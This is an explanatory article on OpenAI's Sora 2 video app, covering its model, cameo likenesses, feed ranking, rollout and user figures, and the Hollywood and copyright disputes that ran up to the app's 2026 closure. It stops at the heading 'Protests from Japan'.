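# The rise and fall of OpenAI's Sora 2 video app, October 2025 to March 2026

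## What the Sora app was and a short chronology

Sora was a phone app from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It looked much like TikTok, with a vertical feed of short clips that people swiped through, liked and commented on, but an AI model, Sora 2, generated the clips. Users typed a description, and the model turned it into a few seconds of video with sound. OpenAI released the app on 30 September 2025, announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close it, and shut it down on 26 April.

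OpenAI used the name Sora for more than one thing. The first Sora was a model that OpenAI previewed in February 2024 and opened to paying ChatGPT subscribers that December, through the website sora.com. The Sora app was a social app built on the model's successor, Sora 2, and OpenAI released the two on the same day.

### From the first Sora to Sora 2

A text-to-video model generates a video from a written description, called a prompt. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), a technical report OpenAI released with the preview of the first Sora, describes the method behind it. One network compresses video into a smaller numerical form, which the software then cuts into patches, each covering a small area of the picture over a short time. In training, the model learns to predict the original patches from noisy versions and text describing the video. To make a new clip, the software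 starts with a grid of patches of pure noise. The model removes the noise to fit the prompt, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. A language model first expands short prompts into long, detailed captions, which is part of why a one-line prompt could produce a whole scene.

Such a system learns how objects behave from its training videos, not from programmed rules about gravity or solid objects, and the first Sora got a good deal wrong. Glass did not shatter properly, food did not always change when eaten, and objects could appear from nowhere in longer clips. Ten months later, with the public release, OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) still acknowledged that the model "often generates unrealistic physics and struggles with complex actions over long durations." That version made clips of up to 20 seconds. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled on the day Sora 2 came out that these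 clips were silent, whereas Google's rival model, Veo 3, had offered sound since May 2025.

Sora 2 was OpenAI's first video model to generate synchronized speech, background noise and sound effects, though other companies' models already had sound. The other improvements described in OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), were in physics and continuity. To illustrate the physics, OpenAI gave the example of a basketball player who misses a shot. Earlier models tended to distort reality to fit the prompt, so the ball might jump through the air to the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. OpenAI added that the new model's remaining mistakes often looked like those of the person in the scene, such as a gymnast stumbling rather than growing an extra arm. It considered this progress because a useful simulation has to be able to show failure. For continuity, users could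 ask for several shots in a row, and the people, objects and setting would carry over from one to the next.

These are OpenAI's own claims, and its launch post supported them with clips it had chosen and no measurements. Reviewers who tried the model were mostly impressed. The reviewer in Android Authority's *I scanned my face in ChatGPT's new Sora app* (2025) had already compared Sora 2 with Veo 3 and praised its realism and physics. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, describes Sora 2 as building on the first Sora but does not explain its design. It lists the broad sources of the training data (the public internet, material from partner companies, and data from users and from OpenAI's own trainers and researchers).

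### Using the app

At launch the Sora app ran only on iPhones and required an invitation. People without one could download the app and sign up for an alert. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* reported that OpenAI planned to start with heavy users of the first Sora and ChatGPT Pro subscribers, then add Plus and Team subscribers, and reach free accounts last. Each new user could invite four others, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite*. Invitation codes were scarce enough that the TechRadar journalist Lance Ulanoff sent OpenAI "more than a few pleading emails", as he wrote in *I tried Sora 2*.

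Once in the app, the user recorded a cameo, a reusable likeness of their face and voice. Ulanoff signed in with a ChatGPT account, set up his phone to film his upper body, read aloud three numbers on the screen, then looked left and up. His first attempt failed and the second worked. A month later, the Android Authority reviewer found that the scan took under ten seconds. Reading the numbers gave the app a voice sample, and VentureBeat described such audio challenges as a safeguard that made it harder to create a cameo of someone else.

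The likenesses were good but had some oddities. Ulanoff had not thought about what to wear, and the gingham shirt he had on that day appeared in every video unless he asked for a different outfit. Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* reports that its reviewer's likeness had a convincing face but a voice that was right only some of the time.

The app then asked who else could use the cameo, and offered "everyone", "mutuals" (people who follow each other), "people I approve" or "only me". Ulanoff kept his to himself, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his to everyone, and strangers filled the feed with videos of him. According to Engadget, people who appeared in someone else's clip through a cameo became "co-owners" of it and could delete it or stop others from altering it. They could also withdraw permission later. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) extended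 this control to other users' unposted drafts, and let people attach standing instructions to their likeness, such as always wearing a fedora.

OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters", and the version of its launch post now online uses the new name throughout. The System Card from the same day still uses "cameo", as do the first press reports.

To make a video, users tapped the plus sign, chose a cameo and wrote a prompt. They could also start from a photo, as long as it had no people in it. Ulanoff's prompt described Altman handing him a goat at the Grand Canyon and included three lines of dialogue. He did not have to specify the camera shots or who was speaking. The dialogue did not fill the whole video, so Sora 2 used the remaining time to show Ulanoff laughing and holding the goat.

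The app blocked some requests. Software checked each prompt before the app generated a video, and checked the frames and soundtrack afterwards. When Ulanoff tried to build a scene around a picture of Marilyn Monroe, the app rejected it as a content violation.

The app took a few minutes to generate a clip and sent a notification when it was ready. Clips lasted 10 seconds at launch. OpenAI later raised the limit to 15 seconds for all users and 25 for Pro subscribers on the web, according to eWeek's *Sora 2 Update*. A clip appeared in the feed only if its maker chose to post it. The maker could instead send it privately to friends or download it with a moving Sora watermark. Watermarked clips soon spread widely on TikTok and Instagram, where many people without an invitation first saw what the app could do.

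Other users could "remix" a posted clip into a new one by changing the prompt or adding their own cameo. The main feed, "For You", used feed ranking, which automatically chose and ordered clips for each user. Ulanoff preferred a second feed, "Latest", where he found more creative ideas. Meta had announced Vibes, a similar feed of AI video, the week before the Sora app launched.

The app was free and carried no advertisements. In early November, the Android Authority reviewer could make 30 videos a day without paying. That month OpenAI began selling extra generations, according to The Decoder's *Sora 2 Android app launches in more countries, introduces paid generations*. Pro subscribers could also use a higher-quality version of the model, Sora 2 Pro.

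### Where people could get it

For its first weeks, the app was open only to people in the United States and Canada. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI dropped the invitation requirement in those countries, Japan and South Korea "for a limited time", and the next day it launched the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025) reproduced the company's posts with those dates. In the same set of announcements, OpenAI said users could make cameos of pets and objects from a short video of them.

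The Android version followed on 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) described it as invitation-only at first. But three days later, the Android Authority reviewer reported that anyone in the US, Canada, Japan or South Korea could join without a code, while people elsewhere still needed one.

The app reached Latin America last, on 18 December. La Nación's *Sora, la aplicación de ChatGPT que permite generar videos, ya está disponible* announced the launch in Argentina "and 10 more countries", though it listed nine: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. OpenAI's statement, which El Cronista quoted, lists the same nine.

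That makes at least seventeen markets. Gizmodo's *Can You Access Sora 2 Outside the US and Canada in 2026?* (2026) lists seven, but omits Latin America. It is more reliable on the places that never received the app, which include Europe, the UK, Australia and India. British subscribers did get the first Sora, on 28 February 2025. In *Sora UK 2026*, Gray (2026) found no specific reason from OpenAI for the UK's exclusion, only a 2024 remark by Altman that new products would generally reach Europe later.

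From 6 October 2025, developers could also use Sora 2 through OpenAI's API, a paid interface that let them build the model into their own software. The API remained available for about five months after the app shut down.

### Terms of measurement

Arguments about how well the app did rely on three measures that are easy to confuse. Downloads are the number of times people have installed an app from a store, even if they never opened it again. Daily active users are the number of people who open it on a given day. Retention is the share of new users who still use it a given number of days after installing it, so if 100 people install an app and 10 still use it a month later, its 30-day retention is 10%. If most people try an app only once, its downloads can keep rising while its daily users fall. In the app's first weeks, OpenAI advertised its downloads, which TechNode Global relayed as more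 than a million in under five days.

Every clip used compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI warned in its launch post that the free allowance would depend on how much compute was available.

### Chronology

On 11 December 2025, according to the timeline in InVideo's *Sora 2*, Disney agreed to invest in OpenAI and license its characters for use in Sora. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI retired Sora 1 for American users, according to a notice on its community forum, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*. This left Sora 2 as its only video tool in the United States. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the app, the website and the API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the decision before OpenAI had set any dates, which OpenAI later gave in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

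| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI releases Sora 2 and the invitation-only iPhone app in the US and Canada | OpenAI |
| 6 October 2025 | Developers get a preview of Sora 2 through the API | Gizmodo |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI lifts the invitation rule in the US, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and adds cameos of pets and objects | BGR |
| 30 October 2025 | The app launches in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam | BGR |
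| 4 November 2025 | The Android version comes out | Bloomberg Law |
| 11 December 2025 | Disney and OpenAI announce their deal | InVideo |
| 18 December 2025 | The app launches in Argentina and nine other Latin American countries | La Nación |
| 13 March 2026 | OpenAI retires the first Sora in the US | *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026* |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will close Sora | Axios |
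| 26 April 2026 | The app and the website close | OpenAI |
| Late June 2026 | Microsoft removes Sora video generation from Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant | Gizmodo |
| 24 September 2026 | OpenAI switches off the API and the Sora 2 models | Gizmodo |

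## OpenAI's case for a social network of generated video

OpenAI had sold the first Sora purely as a tool for people who make videos, but it built a social app around Sora 2. Its staff argued that cameos gave friends a new way to communicate, and that a feed could encourage people to make videos instead of just watching them. They also saw video models as a step towards simulating the physical world.

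### Cameos and communication

The idea for the app came from still images. Before OpenAI released an image generator in ChatGPT, its staff tried the tool and began altering one another's pictures. One person would make a duck, the next would put the duck on somebody's head, and a third would turn the scene upside down. Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead on Sora, described this in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with three of the app's makers. Dimson had worked at Instagram for about seven years and said that creating was the most valuable thing its users did, but that getting them to do it was nearly impossible. With the image generator, his colleagues created for fun because it took so little effort.

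Work on the app began around 4 July 2025. Cameos were one item on a list of ways to remix a video, and Dimson did not expect them to work. Once they did, staff made videos of only each other. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, recalled that a week later "this is still all we do." The team briefly wondered whether that was a good sign and decided it was, because most AI video consisted of beautiful scenes that lacked a human touch, while people were coming back to the app to see their friends.

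In its launch post, OpenAI described cameos as the next step after text messages, emojis and voice notes. It had opened the app to all its employees a week earlier, and some said they had made new friends at the company through it. OpenAI also saw an opening because the big platforms were moving away from the "social graph", the network of people a user knows. It required invitations partly so that people would join with their friends.

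Employees trying out their own company's product are a friendly test group. A week after the launch, Altman described the app more modestly in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, calling it "mostly an entertainment product". He added, though, that small groups were sharing funny clips of each other more than he had expected. That supports part of the original claim, since a clip sent to three friends works much like a message.

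### Rewarding people for making videos

In his launch-day blog post, Altman acknowledged the risk of "an RL-optimized slop feed". RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for a chosen result, and "slop" means low-quality AI content. If the reward is minutes watched, the system learns to show whatever keeps people watching. OpenAI said in its launch post that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app "to maximize creation, not consumption".

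Dimson's argument that this could work was partly a defence of Instagram, his former employer. Instagram originally showed the newest posts first, so the accounts that posted most got the most attention. A user might never scroll past National Geographic's 20 posts a day to see a friend's one picture of a coffee. Instagram began ranking posts to fix this, and Dimson said that in early tests people saw more from those they cared about and posted more themselves. He thought problems could arise later, as Instagram added more posts from strangers and faced strong pressure to sell advertising, which rewards endless scrolling.

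OpenAI's only stated plan for making money from Sora was to charge for extra videos when demand was high, so it would earn revenue when people made clips, not when they watched them. The app also tried to break up long stretches of watching. Sahai cited an article about casinos, which use curved paths so that visitors never have to stop and make a decision, and said Sora did the reverse. After someone had watched a few clips on a subject, a card in the feed could suggest making one.

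Altman also set the standard that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would discontinue the service. He made an exception that fits awkwardly with this standard, saying the app would help users who "truly" wanted to "doom scroll and be angry" because OpenAI did not want to be paternalistic.

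### How the feed chose clips

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes the ranking in general terms, without formulas or weights. Automated tools scanned posted clips, and OpenAI could remove unsuitable ones from the feed, including low-quality clips made mainly as "engagement bait". The system then used several kinds of information to personalize the feed from the remaining clips.

| Signal | What OpenAI said it might use |
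|---|---|
| Activity on Sora | The user's posts, follows, likes, comments and remixes, and a rough location such as the city, based on data like the IP address |
| ChatGPT data | The user's ChatGPT history, unless they switched this off in Sora's settings |
| Engagement with the clip | Views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to "see less content like this" |
| Author | Follower count, other posts and how people had responded to past posts |
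| Safety | Whether the clip broke the rules or was inappropriate |

The system used these signals to predict whether the user might "like to see and riff off of" a clip, with riffing meaning using it as the starting point for their own. It favoured clips from people the user followed or interacted with over clips from strangers.

Users could also steer the ranking by typing what they were in the mood for. OpenAI said it had used its language models to build a recommendation system that could follow such instructions. Altman wrote more cautiously that users would "eventually" be able to describe what they wanted in detail. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a sceptical essay from the first days after the launch, welcomed the feature as more than Facebook, Instagram or TikTok offered. But it said that instructions apparently lasted for only one session, and reported finding no way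 to save preferences or see what the system had inferred about a user. The essay was based on using the website, where the feature did not seem to be available, so it was not a full test.

OpenAI dated the feed document 3 February 2026, but its launch post had already linked to an earlier version. The sceptical essay quoted the original list of signals, which matches the February list almost word for word. The only substantive addition is a request to "see less content like this". The original version also included the principle of favouring people the user knows. Digital Watch's *How OpenAI designs Sora’s recommendation feed for creativity and safety*, which summarized an earlier version, describes the same principles and much the same signals. OpenAI had said it would adjust the details as it learned from real use, but these parts of its public description barely changed in four months.

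Teenagers had extra protections. By default, the app limited how long they could scroll without a break and how many clips they could see in a day. OpenAI described no default scrolling limit for adults. The app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults or let adults start conversations with them. Through ChatGPT's parental controls, parents could turn off personalized ranking, manage the scrolling limits and decide whether their child could use direct messages.

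OpenAI later changed how it described the feed for teenagers. On launch day, its safety page, *Creating with Sora safely*, said the feed was designed "to be appropriate for teens". A later version described the feed as "appropriate for all Sora users", with harmful or age-inappropriate clips filtered out for teen accounts. This suggests that OpenAI moved from one standard for everyone to a stricter one for teenagers. Ekō, a corporate campaign group, reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that the protections failed in its tests.

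### Video models as simulators

OpenAI's hopes for the model itself went well beyond entertainment. Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, explained them in the Sequoia interview by comparing video models with language models. To learn to predict the next piece of text well, a language model has to develop some internal representation of the world the text describes. Peebles argued that the same happens with video, which records the world more directly. He accepted that video contains less intelligence per bit than text, but found it hard to imagine running out of video because there is so much of it.

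Peebles took Sora 2's realistic missed basketball shots as a sign that this was happening. He compared the model to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He thought Sora 2 was good enough for mass use, but that video models needed at least one more such leap before scientists could run experiments inside them. He suggested that simulations might eventually replace some laboratory work in biology. He guessed that the first discovery would come in classical physics, perhaps a better theory of turbulence. He expected less from video in fields such as quantum mechanics, where there is little to film.

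Peebles linked this to the social app through cameos. A cameo gave the model only a little information about a person, but he expected later versions to capture people's relationships and personal histories. The app could then become a "mini alternate reality" where digital copies of users would meet and do office work. He wanted people to get used to the technology, and start working out rules for it, before that happened.

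Altman gave a more practical reason when an online critic contrasted OpenAI's talk of curing cancer with its "AI slop videos". In his reply, which the sceptical essay quotes, he said almost all of OpenAI's research effort was still going into artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. He added that it was also nice to make people smile with new products and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need."

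This supports developing video models more than it supports running a social network. The two goals could even conflict. Peebles said the team had sometimes chosen training data to make the model more fun, such as anime, which users loved but which does not always obey the laws of physics. He did not know whether such simplified images helped or hindered the model's understanding of the real world. The simulation project could evidently continue without the feed. When OpenAI closed the app, it planned to move the Sora team to longer-term work on robotics and "world models" (AI systems that simulate an environment), according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

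### Observers who changed their minds

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first preferred Vibes, Meta's rival feed, and thought the Sora app felt like "a parlor trick". A week later, in *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he wrote that he had done "a complete 180" and that Sora might be the most exciting use of AI so far.

Thompson still enjoyed Vibes. He changed his mind because Sora led the App Store charts and he heard from fans who spent surprising amounts of time making clips. He had relied on an old rule of thumb that 90% of an online service's users only consume, 9% edit or share, and 1% create. Now he wondered whether so few people created simply because it had been too hard. He already had a creative outlet in writing and podcasting for a living, and he thought this had blinded him to how much other people wanted one.

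Thompson placed Sora in a longer history of communication. Printing had made ideas cheap to copy and the internet had made them free to distribute, but people still needed the skill to turn an idea into a finished work. In his view, AI was removing that obstacle. He also saw a gap in the market, which he called a "social umbrella". Instagram had turned towards entertainment from strangers, and this left room for an app built around friends. Earlier apps of this kind had suffered because friends seldom posted much of interest, and Sora could make interesting posts easier to create.

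The technology writer M.G. Siegler had long doubted that social networks of this kind had much lasting value, imagining an endless feed of cute pandas eating ice cream. But in *Sora Soars*, written two days after the launch, he admitted that he could not open the app without spending at least half an hour remixing whatever he saw. He thought "the real genius" was having everyone sign up with their own likeness. A few days later, in *Sora's Slop Hits Different*, he added that the clips were often very funny and that he felt less intimidated about making his own. He concluded that the app was "less about consumption and more about creation."

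Both men wrote within days of the launch, and Siegler asked in each piece whether the app had staying power. He had been an early investor in Vine, a short-video app that Twitter bought and mismanaged. Vine made filming simple enough for anyone, but it "became a network for a lot of really talented amateurs". Siegler already saw that some people on Sora were much better at making AI videos than he was. If Sora went the same way, most people would end up watching the talented few, even if it was easy to join in.

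*Dream machine* (2026), a retrospective written after the app closed, still calls it the "actually significant part" of the Sora 2 launch. Until then, people had mostly made AI video on a desktop computer with a paid subscription, and the app put it on phones, in a social feed.

### Whether the feed could ignore time spent

A feed can use views and likes as signals without being designed to keep people watching, because its goal depends on what the system uses those signals to predict. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two clips. The first gets 400 likes and 5 remixes, and the second gets 100 likes and 40 remixes. A feed designed to maximize likes would rank the first clip higher, while one designed to maximize remixes would rank the second higher. Both would need to count views, because 40 remixes from 1,000 viewers is a much higher rate than 40 from a million.

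So OpenAI could keep its promise, but outsiders could not check whether it did. The stated goal combined what people would "like to see" with what they would "riff off of", and OpenAI never said how much each counted. The sceptical essay treated it as somewhat reassuring that the list of signals did not include the exact scrolling movements and timings that TikTok is known for using. But OpenAI introduced the list with "signals like", so it may not have been complete.

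The contrast between creation and time spent is also doubtful. Siegler's half-hour sessions went largely to making clips, as did the time Thompson's contacts lost to the app, so a feed that encouraged remixing could still be very hard to stop using. Making a clip took minutes, while watching one was instant. Snail Mail's early review, *Sora is more Truth Social than Instagram*, called generation "way too slow for posting to feel good" and the app "built for consumption", whatever OpenAI intended.

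Altman conceded that commercial pressure could interfere with such intentions. OpenAI had considered putting Sora inside ChatGPT. After the closure, he said this would have created incentives leading to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make," according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). He did not specify those decisions in that remark.

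The wellbeing polls could have given a more direct answer. OpenAI was still running them in March 2026, after the closure announcement, although the sceptical essay had predicted that it would quietly drop them, as other companies had done with similar checks. A reporter for The Atlantic was scrolling through the app that month when a pop-up asked how using Sora was affecting their mood. It offered only thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the reporter chose thumbs-down. A question about someone's mood that day is much narrower than Altman's test of whether Sora had improved their life over six months. OpenAI published no results from either.

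OpenAI announced the closure almost exactly six months after Altman set that test, as Reece (2026) pointed out on his blog. The timing alone does not show that Sora failed the test. Reece thought OpenAI had ended the experiment because it was a distraction and cost too much.

### How many users made clips

OpenAI staff gave a few figures in interviews, all from the app's early weeks. Sahai said that almost everyone who got past the invitation screen made a video on their first day, that people made something about 70% of the time when they came back, and that 30% of people posted to the feed. Altman said that "30-something percent" of active users were "active creators" in the first few days, though he had not checked recently.

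The two accounts roughly agree if Altman meant people who posted, but they are hard to reconcile if he meant anyone who made a clip. Either way, the numbers were far above the 1% in Thompson's rule of thumb, which is evidence that the app got its first users to create. But those users had sought out an invitation and were trying something new. Sahai's 70% also appears to count visits rather than people, in which case someone who came back 20 times to make clips would count as much as 20 people who each came back once just to watch.

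He also said that users were generating almost seven million videos a day. The total doesn't show how many people were making them, because some users made a great many. Dimson said he had made about 11,000 himself.

OpenAI never published the share of users who only watched videos, or how users divided their time between watching and making them. Independent research did not provide these figures either. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) studied comments on Sora videos and listed "silent viewers" among the people its method could not capture.

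Even if the early figures had held up, OpenAI would have faced another problem. The more users post, the smaller the average audience for each clip, and Altman himself said that people like to create for others. If a million people each watch 50 clips a day and 1% of them post one clip each, those clips get an average of 5,000 views. If 30% post, the average falls to about 167, and a few popular clips may get most of the views. A small audience is fine for a joke between friends, but less so for someone hoping to be discovered. The sceptical essay predicted that people would lose interest in creating "once they realize they average 5 views." Dimson also expected viewers' attention to become scarce but thought the competition for it would make the videos better.

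## Hollywood's objections, the copyright rules and the Disney deal

Many of the clips people made in the app's first days starred copyrighted characters, such as Pikachu and SpongeBob SquarePants. OpenAI had released Sora 2 under an opt-out rule, which allowed them until their owners objected. Three days after the release, following many complaints, it promised to move towards an opt-in rule, which would require owners to agree first. Film studios, talent agencies and Japanese publishers kept protesting through October. In December Disney, which had reportedly kept its characters out of the app, agreed to license more than 200 of them, but the deal collapsed when OpenAI decided to close Sora.

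### The "end of Hollywood"

Just after the launch, social media posts claimed that Sora 2 was the end of Hollywood. Creative Bloq, a design magazine, reported the claim without naming anyone who had made it, and noted that some of the posts showed the wrong video, a ChatGPT advertisement that the director Miles Jay had shot on 35mm film. A milder post said Hollywood was bound to feel the effects, and included a Sora clip of giant war machines fighting in a 1920s palace, the kind of scene that normally needs a large effects budget.

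Erik Barmack, who writes The Ankler's column on AI and entertainment, made a similar argument in *Sora 2 and the Day Hollywood Went to War*. He wrote that the backlash "isn't just about IP or consent. It's about survival." He feared that studios could replace performers with software that had copied them without payment or permission. He also blamed the industry, because film companies had quietly used the first Sora for planning shots, filler footage and mood reels. Barmack said he had been an early optimist himself. In his view, Sora 2 showed where Hollywood's own enthusiasm for automation and cost-cutting led.

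Others were thinking about cheaper production. In November, Malay Mail (2025) relayed a Hollywood Reporter article in which Guy Danella, president of film at the independent company XYZ Films, said someone had asked whether his company would finance a 90-minute film made entirely with AI for "a couple of million dollars". Danella called such work "Skynet cinema", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, "because it feels like we're coming for the humans."

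The Sora app was far from able to make a film like that. Creative Bloq called predictions of the end of traditional film-making premature, because clips were short and it was still "practically impossible" to keep them consistent enough to build a coherent film. It gave the maximum length as 60 seconds, but the limit at launch was 10, which strengthens its case. A 90-minute film would take 540 ten-second clips, or 216 at the later limit of 25 seconds. Creative Bloq expected people to use Sora 2 for social videos and advertising campaigns.

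Keeping the same faces, rooms and story across hundreds of clips is a harder problem than clip length, since editors build ordinary films from short shots too. Still, Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones* reported that within days of the launch, some users were joining *South Park* clips into episodes and posting them elsewhere. They did not have to design a cast, because the model could already draw characters that viewers knew. In October 2025, Sora 2 could let anyone use a studio's characters, even though it could not replace the studio itself.

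People again said Hollywood was finished when the next impressive model appeared, Seedance 2 from TikTok's owner ByteDance. The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"* describes the reaction to a 15-second clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting, which the film-maker Ruairi Robinson had made with Seedance 2. By then, according to the article, people had become bored with Sora and gone back to "actual entertainment".

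### The opt-out rule

Studios had very little time to respond to OpenAI's plan to make copyright holders opt out. The Wall Street Journal reported the rule on 29 September, the day before the launch. *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025) summarized that report for Reuters. OpenAI had begun telling talent agencies and studios about the rule only in the previous week. But it planned not to generate recognizable public figures without their permission.

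OpenAI also would not accept a blanket opt-out covering everything an artist or studio owned, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. Studios had to list the properties they wanted excluded, so a studio with a century of films would have had to go through its catalogue, and anything it forgot would have stayed available.

Talent agencies were also unsure what the rule was. *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* (Cho, 2025) reported that in late September "no one knew what was going on" in the industry. According to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*, which drew on the Hollywood Reporter's interviews, Altman told some agencies that their clients' likenesses would be off limits unless they opted in, and told others that their clients would be included unless they opted out. An unnamed agency executive said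 the agencies compared notes and "realized we're all hearing different things."

OpenAI reportedly first told WME, one of the largest talent agencies, that each client would have to opt out individually, then that it would not use their likenesses without permission. WME opted out all of its clients anyway. According to Lee (2025) in the Los Angeles Times, the agency's position was that "artists should have a choice in how they show up in the world".

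OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, gave a more orderly account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). Chang said there had been a "thoughtful, deliberative process" and that OpenAI had consulted rights holders before and after the release. The agencies complained that OpenAI had said different things to different people, but they did not deny that it had talked to them.

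### Characters in the feed

The results were visible as soon as people opened the app. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes videos of Pikachu stealing from a CVS pharmacy, SpongeBob dressed as Hitler giving a speech about "the scourge of fish", a convincing scene from a nonexistent episode of *The Simpsons*, and Rick and Morty inside several video games. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) gives the example of a user who put Ronald McDonald into the dating show *Love Is Blind*.

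Japanese characters were especially popular. The Japan Times described a feed full of Pokémon, *One Piece* and *Dragon Ball Z*. One widely shared clip used Altman's cameo, which was open to anyone. In it, the generated Altman watches Pokémon run through a field, turns to the camera and says, "I hope Nintendo doesn't sue us."

Some users took such clips as evidence of what OpenAI had trained the model on. One person wrote on X that Sora 2 could apparently reconstruct a whole side mission from a *Cyberpunk* video game, and concluded that it had learned from gameplay videos on YouTube. Another replied that the mission was on YouTube countless times, so of course the model could reproduce it. An accurate copy suggests that the training data included similar footage, but it cannot show which website the footage came from.

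### OpenAI's change of rule

OpenAI began to retreat almost at once. Around 3 October, The Decoder reported that the app had apparently started blocking prompts that mentioned properties such as *South Park*. That day Altman announced two changes in a blog post, *Sora update #1*. He promised to give rights holders finer control over how people could use their characters, through a system "similar to the opt-in model" that already covered people's faces and voices, with some extra settings. OpenAI also planned to start charging for video generation and share some of the revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear.

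Altman presented this as an opportunity for rights holders. He said many were "very excited" about what he called "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to decide how people could use their characters, "including not at all". OpenAI aimed to make the app attractive enough that many would choose to take part. Altman also acknowledged "how deep the connection between users and Japanese content is", and warned that some clips that should be blocked would still get through.

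News reports, including Bloomberg Law's, described this as a switch to opt-in. Altman compared the new system to the opt-in rule for people's faces, but he did not say that the app would bar every character until its owner agreed. An opt-out rule can also let an owner choose "not at all". Altman gave no date for the change beyond "soon".

OpenAI went further on 20 October, when it announced new policies with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the main talent agencies. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025), an NPR report, covered the announcement. Most of the policies concerned the protection of performers' faces and voices. This was a separate dispute, in which the talent agencies were the first to raise concerns and the actor Bryan Cranston had alerted the union to possible abuses. But OpenAI also said it would block well-known characters on its public feed and take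 down existing clips that broke the rules.

| Date | Copyrighted characters | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Allowed unless the owner opted out, property by property | No recognizable public figures without their permission |
| 3 October 2025 | Altman promises owners control "similar to the opt-in model" | No change to the basic rule |
| 20 October 2025 | OpenAI says it will block well-known characters on the public feed | OpenAI says artists, performers and other individuals can decide whether and how the app simulates them |

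The new filters were strict and also easy to get around. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that the app was refusing all sorts of prompts, including some for characters in the public domain. According to Creative Bloq, other users got protected characters past the filters by changing the characters' names or starting from unofficial pictures. A filter that looks for names can cause both problems, because it can block a harmless request that contains a name and miss a request that describes the character without it. Some users complained that the app had become useless, though their complaints don't show whether the limits drove many users away.

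Critics doubted that the protests had surprised OpenAI. Altman said in a question-and-answer session that seeing the videos had "felt more different to images than people expected." Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, accused OpenAI of "highly orchestrated gaslighting to maximize the media coverage." Chang told Bloomberg Law that the launch was "absolutely not a press stunt" and that he would have handled a stunt differently.

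OpenAI had good reason to expect objections. In March 2025 its image generator had drawn criticism for producing many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Copyright law protects characters but not styles, so Sora's clips were legally riskier than the Ghibli-style pictures. OpenAI was already defending several copyright lawsuits. This does not show that it wanted the scandal. It was used to releasing products quickly and might have accepted the risk.

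### Protests from Hollywood

The best-known statements came after Altman's post, so they can't have prompted it. Scientific American attributed the first restrictions to a wave of complaints in the two days after the launch. The later statements pressed OpenAI to keep its promises and disputed who should be responsible.

Charles Rivkin, chairman of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, responded on 6 October in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025). He said that videos infringing its members' films, shows and characters had "proliferated" on the app and across social media. He quoted Altman's word "soon" and demanded "immediate and decisive action". He said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility and "not rightsholders'".

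Creative Artists Agency (CAA) followed two days later. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI’s Sora*, the agency asked whether OpenAI believed that artists deserved payment and credit or that it could "just steal" their work. CAA said the answer was obvious, but that it was open to hearing OpenAI's solutions. United Talent Agency called the unpaid use of its clients' work and likenesses "exploitation, not innovation".

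Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, told NPR that an opt-out system was impractical because rights holders could not feasibly find every possible use of their material. The task gets harder as the number of clips grows, because each user can put a character into a new scene in minutes, while the owner has to search for the results on Sora and everywhere else people repost them.

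Disney was the only studio that reporters identified as having acted on its own. Reuters' *Hollywood talent agency CAA says OpenAI’s Sora poses risk to creators’ rights* cited people familiar with the matter who said Disney had opted out of the app. Cho reported that some people at the agencies wondered whether the studios were doing enough.

### Protests from Japan

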